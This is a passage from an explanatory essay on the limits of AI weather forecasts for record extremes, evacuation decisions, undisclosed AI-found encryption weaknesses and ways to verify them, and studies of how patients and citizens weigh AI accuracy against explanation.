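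Across all weather in 2020, the AI models generally beat the physical model, except that Pangu-Weather was worse on temperature. On record-breaking weather, the physical model beat all three AI models at almost every lead time, though its advantage was smaller beyond five days. The AI models forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

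Choosing cases by their outcome can be misleading, because a model that constantly forecast records would look good on days when records were broken. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and the physical model still did better. The huge number of cases overstates the evidence, since one heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring points. The study did not test AIFS or DeepMind's cyclone model.

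*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines an encouraging exception, the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024, which had no precedent there. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, GraphCast predicted it well, possibly because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. This fits Sun's result for the two oceans. AI models may be able to forecast an event that is new to one region, but probably not one that is new to the whole world.

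The AI models also tended to miss the same record-breaking events, perhaps because they were trained on the same data. A second AI model is therefore a weak check on the first. If a physical model forecasts unprecedented heat and several AI models do not, the AI models' better average scores are a poor reason to trust them over it.

### From the forecast to an evacuation order

By 8 October, the day before Isaias struck, officials had ordered evacuations in seven counties along Florida's Gulf coast (Wood, 2026, *Officials have ordered evacuations along the Gulf coast in seven counties*). *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties* (ABC News, 2026) describes further orders in Alabama. While the storm's path is still uncertain, officials have to decide whether to order evacuations.

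A standard way to analyse the decision compares the cost of acting, *C*, with the loss that acting would prevent if the storm hit, *L*. If *p* is the probability of a hit, evacuation is worthwhile on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose one official estimates that evacuating a town would cost $20 million and prevent $400 million of harm. Evacuation is then worthwhile if the forecast probability is above 5%. Another official, who gives more weight to possible deaths, puts the harm at $2 billion, which lowers the threshold to 1%. If the forecast probability is 3%, the first official tells people to stay and the second tells them to leave, although both believe the forecast.

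Alet and colleagues used this kind of calculation to score DeepMind's wind forecasts and found them more valuable than those of ECMWF's physical ensemble at every ratio of cost to loss they examined. Increasing the ensemble from 50 forecasts to 1,000 helped most at low ratios, because a single member of a 50-member ensemble already represents a probability of 2%. The score takes the ratio as given, so someone still has to decide how to weigh a small chance of many deaths against the certain disruption of thousands of lives.

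The outcome also doesn't show who chose the right threshold. If the hurricane turns away, the 3% forecast and the order to leave may both have been right. Meteorologists can collect hundreds of 3% forecasts and check that about 3% of the storms arrived, but they can't tell from this whether officials should have acted at 1% or at 5%. Evacuations can also kill people, as in 2005, when dozens died while fleeing the Houston area ahead of Hurricane Rita, which then largely missed the city. False alarms may make residents less willing to leave next time, and nobody can observe how many would have died without a particular order.

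Local 10 reports that the NHC knowingly gives up a little accuracy to keep its official forecasts steady, because a track that swings back and forth makes large evacuations harder to plan. Cangialosi and colleagues can measure both accuracy and steadiness, but their scores don't show how much accuracy is worth giving up for steadiness.

Residents also make their own judgements. WSB-TV's *Hurricane Isaias* (2026) reported that some homeowners in Navarre Beach, west of Destin, were following the evacuation orders while others were preparing to stay.

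## Encryption weaknesses found by AI and kept secret

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Neither company would name the algorithms or publish its methods. Very few people are allowed to examine these results, whereas anyone can compare DeepMind's hurricane forecasts with where the storms went.

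Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that seem too hard to solve without the key. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers trust them because experts have failed for decades to solve them, so internet security already depended on a track record of failed attacks. One successful attack can end that record, and anyone who has the attack can test it.

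### What the companies announced

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They are also withholding the exact dates of discovery.

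They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms that the US standards agency, NIST, chose to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

Anthropic has published other attacks. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk. On 30 November, the company published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. This attack is unrelated to the secret findings.

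### Who has checked the findings

Two companies found weaknesses separately, but they have not said whether they found the same one. Each discovery would be good evidence for the other only if both companies found the same weakness.

On 2 December, three US agencies had said in a joint statement that the discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use" but did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's classified networks, published the statement on its website. The agencies made this assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", so it is not fully independent.

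The NSA also issued its own notice that day, calling the discoveries, together with the prospect of quantum computers, "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They are compatible, though, because a weakness that nobody can exploit today may still endanger a secret that has to be kept for twenty years. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later.

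The clearest confirmation came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms and said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. His remarks do not establish whether British experts tested the finding or relied on the American account. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been "briefed on something" and called it a big deal, but this does not show that Cloudflare tested the finding.

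Outsiders can verify very little of this. They can connect to the companies' servers to see which encryption is in use, and so check whether the companies switch by 2027. But quantum computers alone would be reason enough to switch, so switching wouldn't prove that the weaknesses exist. Outsiders have to take on trust whether they exist, how serious they are and whether anyone else has found them.

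The first of these is fairly easy to believe, because two rival companies and two governments have staked their reputations on it. Any view of how serious the weaknesses are has much less support. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) points out that neither the companies nor the US government has said whether the findings break the affected algorithms or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

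### How people reacted

Rumours about encryption discoveries began before any official statement. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) in late November to assess such claims, when no public evidence confirmed a practical break. After the warnings of 2 December, people speculated online that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

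*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official as saying, "People don't need to hoard food. The world is not ending." Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* that the news was a big deal but not the end of the world, and advised people to keep their software up to date.

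Caputo and colleagues report that bitcoin fell sharply during the week while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. Tsai quotes a report that, within hours of the government's warning, the owners of four wallets untouched since bitcoin's earliest days moved 50 bitcoins from each to a more secure type of address. On 5 December the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but The Rupture Brief reports that it had lost the gain by mid-afternoon. These prices are evidence of what investors feared, but most investors knew no more about the weaknesses than anyone else.

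In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) objects to how the government handled the disclosure. He argues that officials should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST, not the NSA, should speak for the government. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made the companies halt AI research on cryptography and has proposed rules for resuming it. The companies oppose restricting such research, arguing that laboratories in other countries could make the same discoveries.

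### Challenges and fingerprints

A company can prove that it has a secret method without publishing it, and mathematicians did this long before computers. In 1535, when Niccolò Tartaglia had a secret way to solve certain cubic equations, a rival set him thirty problems in a public contest. Tartaglia solved them all and kept the method to himself. Anyone could check his answers by putting them into the equations. For example, *x* = 2 solves *x*³ + 6*x* = 20, because 8 + 12 = 20.

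Outsiders could test a claimed attack on an encryption method by generating a new secret key and asking the company to recover it. They must generate the key themselves, since the company could already know a key it had made. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a full attack such as the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify. The company can send its code to other people, who check whether it recovers keys from a weaker version of the scheme.

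A modest speed-up is much harder to demonstrate. Suppose breaking a cipher should take 2¹²⁸ steps and a new attack needs only 2¹⁰⁰. The attack is about 270 million times faster, but a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish. Green suggests formal proofs in Lean for such cases, with experts checking that the theorem is the right one, as volunteers did for the Riemann hypothesis.

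A dated fingerprint shows only that a document existed on a certain day and has not changed since. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later revealed that they spelled *ut tensio, sic vis*, his law that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. Today a researcher would use a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string, 64 characters long in the case of the common function SHA-256. Changing one comma in the document produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its string or to find a second document with the same string.

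If the secret document is short, people can guess likely sentences and check whether their fingerprints match the document's. The author can prevent this by adding a long random number to the document before computing the fingerprint, then revealing the number later. A fingerprint does not show that the document is correct, because people can compute a fingerprint for a false claim too.

The companies' joint statement included neither a challenge nor a fingerprint. A challenge would probably have revealed which algorithm was weak, but a properly made fingerprint would have revealed nothing and taken almost no effort. It would have let people confirm later what each company knew in December 2026.

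### Inspection by a few on behalf of many

Anthropic's lattice results show what independent inspectors can add. On 16 November, two weeks before publication, the company gave the results to several members of CIRG, whose website lists 21 members, most of them university researchers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that against the current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computing than known attacks. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, a 302-digit number, would be far too few for it to succeed. The attack matters because it shows that enlarging the standards in a certain way would add less security than cryptographers had believed.

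Anthropic also published the lattice results, so other cryptographers could check CIRG's judgement. They cannot check the secret findings, and the NSA's history gives reasons both to trust the agency and to doubt it.

In the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA) helped IBM with the encryption standard DES, and the designers would not explain some of the numbers in it. Outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new attack, which DES resisted unusually well. IBM's Don Coppersmith later confirmed that the designers had known about the attack and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. But in 2013 leaked documents pointed to a back door that the NSA had placed in a random-number generator. NIST had made the generator a standard and later withdrew it. In both cases the public took years to learn whether its trust had been justified.

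### Proving a claim without revealing the method

In a zero-knowledge proof, one person convinces another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ben is colour-blind and has two socks that look identical to him. Anna tells him that one is red and the other green. To test her, Ben holds one in each hand, shows them to Anna, puts them behind his back and either swaps them or doesn't. He then brings them out and asks her whether he swapped them.

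If the socks really differ in colour, Anna always knows. If they are identical, she can only guess, and is right half the time. The chance that she guesses correctly twenty times in a row is

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. Ben can then be confident that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which sock is red.

A video of the test would not convince anyone else, because Anna and Ben could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. Only Ben knows that he chose them unpredictably. To convince the public, cryptographers replace Ben's choices with the output of a hash function applied to data that the prover, here Anna, has already fixed. The prover cannot choose that output, and anyone can check the finished proof.

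Anthropic is already developing such proofs for another purpose. Its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a provider commits to a particular AI model and then proves that a response came from it.

A zero-knowledge proof has already been used to support a similar withheld finding. In March 2026 Google researchers reported that a future quantum computer would need fewer than 1,200 error-corrected qubits, its basic units of information, to break the elliptic-curve encryption that protects Bitcoin. They kept their circuit design secret but published a zero-knowledge proof that the circuit performed the central calculation correctly on randomly chosen inputs and stayed within the stated size.

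The following month the security firm Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's proof software to forge a proof that was accepted as showing it had an even better circuit. Google fixed the bugs, which hadn't affected its own result. As with Lean's kernel, people who rely on such a proof also rely on the program behind it.

Anthropic and OpenAI could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they have a program that recovers keys for a particular algorithm, without revealing how it works. But they would have to name the algorithm, and that alone might help another laboratory with a strong AI model find the weakness. They could instead prove only that at least one algorithm on a long list is weak, but that would be of little use to someone deciding what to replace. For now, confidential inspection by more independent cryptographers, as Soghoian proposes, seems the most practical way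 to strengthen the evidence.

### How fast to replace encryption

Even a perfect proof that the weaknesses are real would not determine how quickly the world should respond. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for the timing. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker can break it. Some information will be exposed if

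*x* + *y* > *z*

A hospital that must keep its records private for 25 years (*x*) and needs five years to replace its systems (*y*) depends on the old encryption holding for 30 years. The hospital can estimate *x* and *y*. The secret findings are evidence about how long the encryption will hold (*z*), but even the people who have seen them cannot be sure of *z*, because attacks tend to improve.

Organisations with access to at least some of the secret information have chosen different timetables. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the American deadlines below come from an executive order President Trump signed in June, before the announcement.

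| Who decides | Which systems | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | their own | first half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| NSA | national security systems | "immediately accelerate" |
| US executive order | most important government systems | 2030 for exchanging keys, 2031 for digital signatures |
| US executive order | remaining government systems | 2035 |
| NCSC | highest-priority systems in Britain | end of 2030 |

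The NCSC accepts that the discovery is valid but has not changed its date. The difference is partly practical, since an AI company can update its servers faster than a health service can replace thousands of old devices. The rest depends on how much money and disruption people will accept to reduce a risk of unknown size. The decision is also collective, because both ends of a connection must support the new encryption. A bank that upgrades early must either keep supporting the old encryption for customers with old phones or cut them off.

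Most people making these choices cannot see the evidence, but they can choose measures that depend less on it. CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine two algorithms based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. It also recommends designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace any algorithm. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) also considers this ability a better measure of readiness than faith in one algorithm. These precautions also help if the new standards turn out to be weaker than expected, a possibility that Anthropic's lattice results make somewhat harder to dismiss.

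Most people will not make the decision themselves. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and devices with automatic updates will get it without doing anything.

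## What people ask of AI in medicine and in public decisions

Patients and voters can refuse what an AI system offers more easily than internet users can refuse the encryption that is usually chosen for them, so researchers have asked patients and voters what they would want before accepting it. London's argument that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine has plenty of public support. Support is weaker outside medicine, and few studies cover decisions that bind a whole society.

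### Two citizens' juries

In a citizens' jury, a small group chosen to resemble the population hears evidence on a policy question for several days, discusses it and votes. In February 2019 two juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each spent five days on whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate. According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021), the organisers picked the jurors from 451 applicants to match England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also matched the jurors' initial views on automation to a national survey, and an independent panel checked the materials for bias.

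The jurors chose between three imaginary systems:

- System A was less accurate than human experts but could explain every step of its reasoning.
- System B was as accurate as human experts and could show which factors mattered, but not how.
- System C was more accurate than human experts and gave no explanation.

They voted on four uses of AI. The last column gives the number who thought it very or fairly important for the person affected to receive an explanation.

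| Decision | System A | System B | System C | Explanation important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Assessing whether an offender will reoffend | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the two medical cases, jurors thought accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. One group compared a transplant match to winning the lottery, where you only need to know that you have won. At least ten jurors considered an explanation important for kidney patients but still voted for the system that gave none. The few who chose System B hoped that some explanation would help patients avoid another stroke or improve their chances of getting a kidney. Jurors also worried that doctors would lose their skills, and asked who would be responsible if an unexplained diagnosis proved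 fatal.

For job applications, jurors wanted rejected candidates to learn how to do better next time. They gave accuracy little weight because they didn't think a job necessarily had one best candidate. The criminal justice case caused the most heated debate. Some jurors doubted that any AI system could judge whether a person would reoffend, and one thought accuracy mattered less because the data were "so subjective anyway". Many wanted explanations so that people could find and challenge bias, although others hoped that AI would correct the biases of individual police officers.

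These reasons suggest that jurors cared about accuracy when they believed a question had a right answer. Doctors can usually find out later whether a patient had a stroke, but an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

The majorities in the medical votes are large enough to be convincing even in a group of 36. The criminal justice vote is weak evidence of a preference, because a split at least as uneven as 15, 13 and 8 would occur about a third of the time if jurors picked among the three systems at random. The recruitment result comes mainly from Coventry, where 14 of 18 jurors chose System B, while Manchester's jurors divided equally among the three. The firmest finding is therefore that support for the unexplained system fell from more than 30 jurors to fewer than 10 when the subject changed from medicine to recruitment and criminal justice.

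The choice of witnesses may have exaggerated that drop. In the medical cases, the jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker at a stroke charity. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from any rejected applicants or defendants. The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to create a clear dilemma. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that a simple model that people can follow is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, in which case nobody has to give up accuracy to get an explanation.

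Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a universal legal right to an explanation might not serve people's interests, and that rules should differ between domains. The findings informed official British guidance on explaining AI decisions.

In all four scenarios, the system judged one patient, applicant or offender at a time, so none was a collective decision. Kidney matching comes closest, because a kidney that goes to one patient cannot go to another, but the jurors were mainly thinking about successful transplants and did not have to agree on who deserves priority. Their votes are therefore weak evidence of what people would want from an AI system that drafts a pension reform.

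### Stakes, scarcity and the price of an explanation

Surveys that ask only whether people would like an explanation can be misleading. Van der Veer and colleagues cite one in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the survey did not ask whether they would give up any accuracy for it. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies that asked both questions, with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain.

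In the first three studies, people rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for AI to be explainable in 20 real uses. The average in nationally representative samples was about 3.7 in both countries. Reviewing parole ranked near the top and organising photos at the bottom. High-stakes uses scored about 1.5 points higher than low-stakes ones, and uses that distribute something scarce, such as jobs or medical care, scored about 0.6 points higher than the rest.

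High stakes and scarcity often go together, so Nussberger and colleagues then varied them separately. They described five decisions, including who gets a vaccine and which insurance claims to accept, with high or low stakes and with scarce or plentiful resources. Among 84 people, high stakes raised the importance people placed on an explanation by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49.

The pattern reversed when participants had to trade explanation against accuracy. They moved a slider between a system that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned further when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same cases in which they had said explanation mattered most.

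The average lean was only about a quarter of the standard deviation of the answers, so many people must have leaned the other way. The effects of stakes and scarcity were weaker still. In a larger study of 1,344 people, each person saw only one version of each decision and so could not compare high stakes with low stakes. Nussberger and colleagues call the effects in that study "extremely small". They also acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it sound more attractive.

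Accuracy is hard to define for some of the decisions Nussberger and colleagues used. An allocation of vaccines can be called accurate only if people have already agreed on who should come first. They mention a case in which administrators received Covid-19 vaccines before frontline health workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple set of rules that people had written by hand. A more accurate calculation would not have helped if the rules were wrong, but an explanation would have shown who was responsible for them.

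This may be why jurors and survey participants differed over hiring. Hiring was one of the five decisions in the slider studies, where people generally favoured accuracy, but jurors who spent days discussing recruitment began to question what an accurate choice of candidate would be.

### What would persuade patients

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,000 US adults each chose six times between two imaginary clinic visits for a rash. In every visit, an AI system made the first diagnosis from a photograph. The visits varied randomly in how accurate the system was, whether a clinician was present, who had approved the system and what information was given about its training data.

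Accuracy had the largest effect. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI outperformed specialists than if it was worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points. FDA approval and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious medical centre, each added 11.1. Certification by the local hospital added 7.8, even though a local check is the best evidence that a system works on that hospital's own patients.

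Accuracy's lead comes partly from the comparison with systems that are worse than a patient's own doctor, which few people would choose. Raising accuracy from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's added only 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence added. Once a system is as accurate as a general practitioner, having a clinician present seems to win over more patients than making the system more accurate.

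In another survey experiment, *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, official approval, high performance and oversight by a health professional each also increased people's intention to use a medical AI device. Approval had the largest estimated effect, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank the three.

Every visit that Bracic and colleagues described involved AI, so nobody could choose a visit without it. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 524 US adults chose among ways to diagnose a complex case, and 62.8% most trusted a physician working without AI. About 27% preferred a physician who consulted AI for a second opinion, and 8% preferred AI with a physician checking it. Halsey (2025), in *Clinicians Who Tout Use of AI Risk Undermining Patient Trust, Study Finds*, describes an experiment in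 which potential patients rated doctors who advertised using AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, even if the doctors used it only for administration.

Some patients want AI to do better than doctors before they trust it. In a survey of men with prostate cancer, 55.5% said they would trust AI more if it proved more accurate than doctors, but only 31.8% said they would if it proved equally accurate (*Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*).

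These studies share a practical weakness, because they gave participants information that real patients seldom receive. Bracic and colleagues note that clinics rarely tell patients how well an AI system performs or who has approved it. Their experiment also did not offer participants an explanation of the diagnosis, so it cannot show how much accuracy people would give up to get one. It does show that patients respond to several kinds of independent check.

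### Explanations for a wrong diagnosis

An explanation may not help a patient judge whether a diagnosis is right. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 623 people who had no medical background. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Participants decided whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph both with and without help from an AI system, which was right about ten and wrong about two.

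All participants saw the system's answer and its confidence level. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to also see an explanation, which was either a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or text written by a language model. The table shows how many percentage points AI assistance added to people's accuracy.

| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
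|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The losses in the middle column grew when people were given explanations, and they grew most with written ones. We would expect this if the explanations simply made people more likely to agree with the AI, whereas explanations that helped people recognise its mistakes would have reduced the losses. In one case, the system mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the language model's explanation supported the mistake by pointing out that the mole's two halves did not match.

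Overall accuracy still rose because the system was usually right. For written explanations the calculation is

(10/12) × 13.4 − (2/12) × 21.1 ≈ 7.7

If the AI had been right only half the time and people had followed it just as readily, they would have lost about 4 points:

(1/2) × 13.4 − (1/2) × 21.1 ≈ −3.9

An explanation like this is therefore only as useful as the system behind it, and it gives a person at home very little help in judging that system.

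The evidence that written explanations cause extra harm is not strong. Each participant saw two wrong answers, and the difference from the group without explanations was narrowly significant (*p* = 0.035). The four groups did not differ reliably in overall accuracy. The explanations came from GPT-4V, a 2023 model, and newer models may be better at expressing doubt or at sounding convincing.

By contrast, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that even explanations for an AI's mistakes can help people interpret radiology reports. In some tasks where both the participants and the AI had been wrong, the participants moved to the correct answer after seeing the explanation. The study attributes this to people reflecting on their own reasoning. Explanations can evidently help people without medical training, but a particular explanation may not.

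### Are doctors better at catching mistakes?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Without AI, their first answer was correct 11.5% of the time, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong suggestions barely affected their accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall.

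The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. The doctors' accuracy started at 11.5%, so a wrong suggestion could not have lowered it by 21 points, as it did for the lay participants. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, so clinical experience probably offers some protection.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

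The suggestions were simulated, and a product that was wrong so often would probably not reach a clinic. Even so, the experiment shows that a clinician, whose presence is one of the things patients value most, may not catch the AI's errors. The Swedish screening trial provided better evidence because it measured how well radiologists and the software performed together.

When people see the AI's answer may also matter. Xu and colleagues showed it to some participants before they gave their own. Among physicians who received written explanations, seeing the AI's answer first raised by 19 percentage points the share who were right only when the AI was right. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the researchers suggest users commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This seems sensible, but its benefit is still uncertain because final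 accuracy was about the same in either order.

Doctors' confidence is a poor guide to whether an explanation has helped. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists were more confident and more trusting when the AI's results came with explanations. That is good only if they trust the system more when it is right than when it is wrong. *MDEF-AI*, a proposal for evaluating medical AI, cites systematic reviews in which explanations did not consistently improve decisions or even raise trust.

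### An AI system that sets the EU budget

All of these medical experiments relied on researchers knowing the correct diagnosis, but nobody knows the correct budget for the European Union. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) therefore measured whether people regarded the budget decision as legitimate.

In April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel each read one of three descriptions of how the EU sets its annual budget:

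- Politicians decide. The European Commission drafts a budget, and the member states' governments and the European Parliament negotiate and approve it. This is roughly how it works today.
- AI advises. An AI system uses all available data to calculate the "optimal" division of the money, and the politicians then debate the proposal and can change it.
- AI decides. The system makes the same calculation, auditors check it, and the Commission's president and its budget commissioner sign it.

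All three groups saw an identical pie chart of the spending, so any difference in their answers came from how the decision was made. Starke and Lünich divide legitimacy into three parts. Input legitimacy is whether citizens can take part and influence the decision. Throughput legitimacy is whether the process is fair and appropriate. Output legitimacy concerns the results, and they measured it by asking whether the budget would achieve its goals and whether people accepted it. The average scores, from 1 to 5, were:

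| | Politicians decide | AI advises | AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence (input) | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.45 |
| Fairness of the process (throughput) | 2.92 | 2.84 | 2.55 |
| Achieving the goals (output) | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.18 |
| Acceptance of the budget (output) | 3.15 | 3.12 | 2.67 |

When the AI system decided alone, every score fell. The smallest drop, 0.19, was in people's belief that the budget would achieve its goals, and it is close to what chance could produce. When AI only advised, people found the process about as fair as when politicians decided without it, expected about the same results and accepted the budget just as readily. Only the score for citizens' influence clearly fell, perhaps because a computer had replaced the Commission in writing the first draft. That score was already very low without AI, so people felt they had only slightly less say.

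The last two rows show that people expected the AI system's budget to do nearly as well as the politicians' budget but were much less willing to accept it, even though the two budgets were the same. They seem to have objected mainly to who decided. Starke and Lünich had wrongly predicted that people would expect better results from AI than from politicians.

A literature review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), reports that legitimacy increased in the experiment when AI supported human decision-makers instead of replacing them. This increase is only relative to AI deciding alone. According to these results, a government that already leaves the budget to politicians would gain no legitimacy by adding an AI adviser.

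The participants were volunteers with an interest in surveys, and 59% had a university education. They answered more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Few people have strong feelings about the EU budget, and the description did not say what the AI system was supposed to optimise. Farmers and climate campaigners might both accept the "optimal" budget in the abstract, then object once they saw whose money it cut. Opinion was divided even in 2019, when a quarter of Europeans in a survey cited by Starke and Lünich were at least somewhat in favour of letting AI make important decisions about running their country.

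Having politicians make the final decision may not reduce the demand for explanations. In the first study by Nussberger and colleagues, 170 people rated explanations as about equally important whether an AI system made the decision or only recommended one to a person. The study covered everyday and professional uses, not national policy, but it suggests that voters might accept a budget that politicians chose with an AI's advice and still want to know why the AI proposed it.

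### Accepting a decision one voted against

Political decisions also have to be acceptable to people who wanted something else. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system designed to encourage it. An AI interviewer asks people about their personal experiences of a policy issue, and an interactive display then shows these experiences next to predicted support for different policies.

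In a randomised experiment, 181 people all encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. An AI display passed on the experiences of people who would be affected. Participants who used it considered the decisions more legitimate, showed more trust and reported a better understanding of other people's views. The AI system did not choose the policy or explain its own reasoning, but the experiences of those affected may be more relevant to someone on the losing side than an account of how a computer weighed the data.

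The experiment was small, and the participants had nothing to lose. Someone whose pension is about to shrink may be less impressed by a stranger's story. Such a display could also make a bad or unfair decision feel legitimate, for example by leaving out the experiences of a group that stands to lose. Starke and Lünich warn of the opposite problem, that voters may reject a system that is transparent and fair. People's ratings of a decision's legitimacy therefore do not show whether they have good reason to accept it.

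### Preferences, behaviour and right answers

Apart from the diagnostic experiments, nearly all of this evidence comes from asking people about imaginary situations, and they may behave differently with a real system. Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people avoided an AI system's joke recommendations because it seemed opaque, even though they knew it outperformed humans. The jurors, however, had said they would accept an opaque system that outperformed humans for strokes and kidneys. In the mole experiment, people followed the AI too readily. Stated preferences are therefore weak evidence of how much patients will rely on a real system, and a hospital would need to observe this directly.

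The mole experiment tested whether an explanation helps someone spot an incorrect diagnosis, so it does not prove that people are wrong to want explanations either. The jurors often wanted them for other reasons. A rejected job applicant who learns that a missing qualification counted heavily against them can get it, even if they cannot judge whether the system is accurate. A defendant can object that a factor is unfair even if it predicts crime. But these uses require the explanation to be true. If a language model that had no part in the decision supplies a plausible but false explanation, the applicant could pursue the wrong qualification.

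For medicine, the studies together support publishing a system's accuracy, having an outside body approve the system and keeping a clinician responsible, as long as somebody also tests how well the clinician and the system perform together. Explanations should pass a similar test before anyone relies on them as a safeguard. For public decisions, some evidence, mainly from one experiment on one budget, suggests that people accept AI as an adviser to elected politicians but not as a replacement for them.

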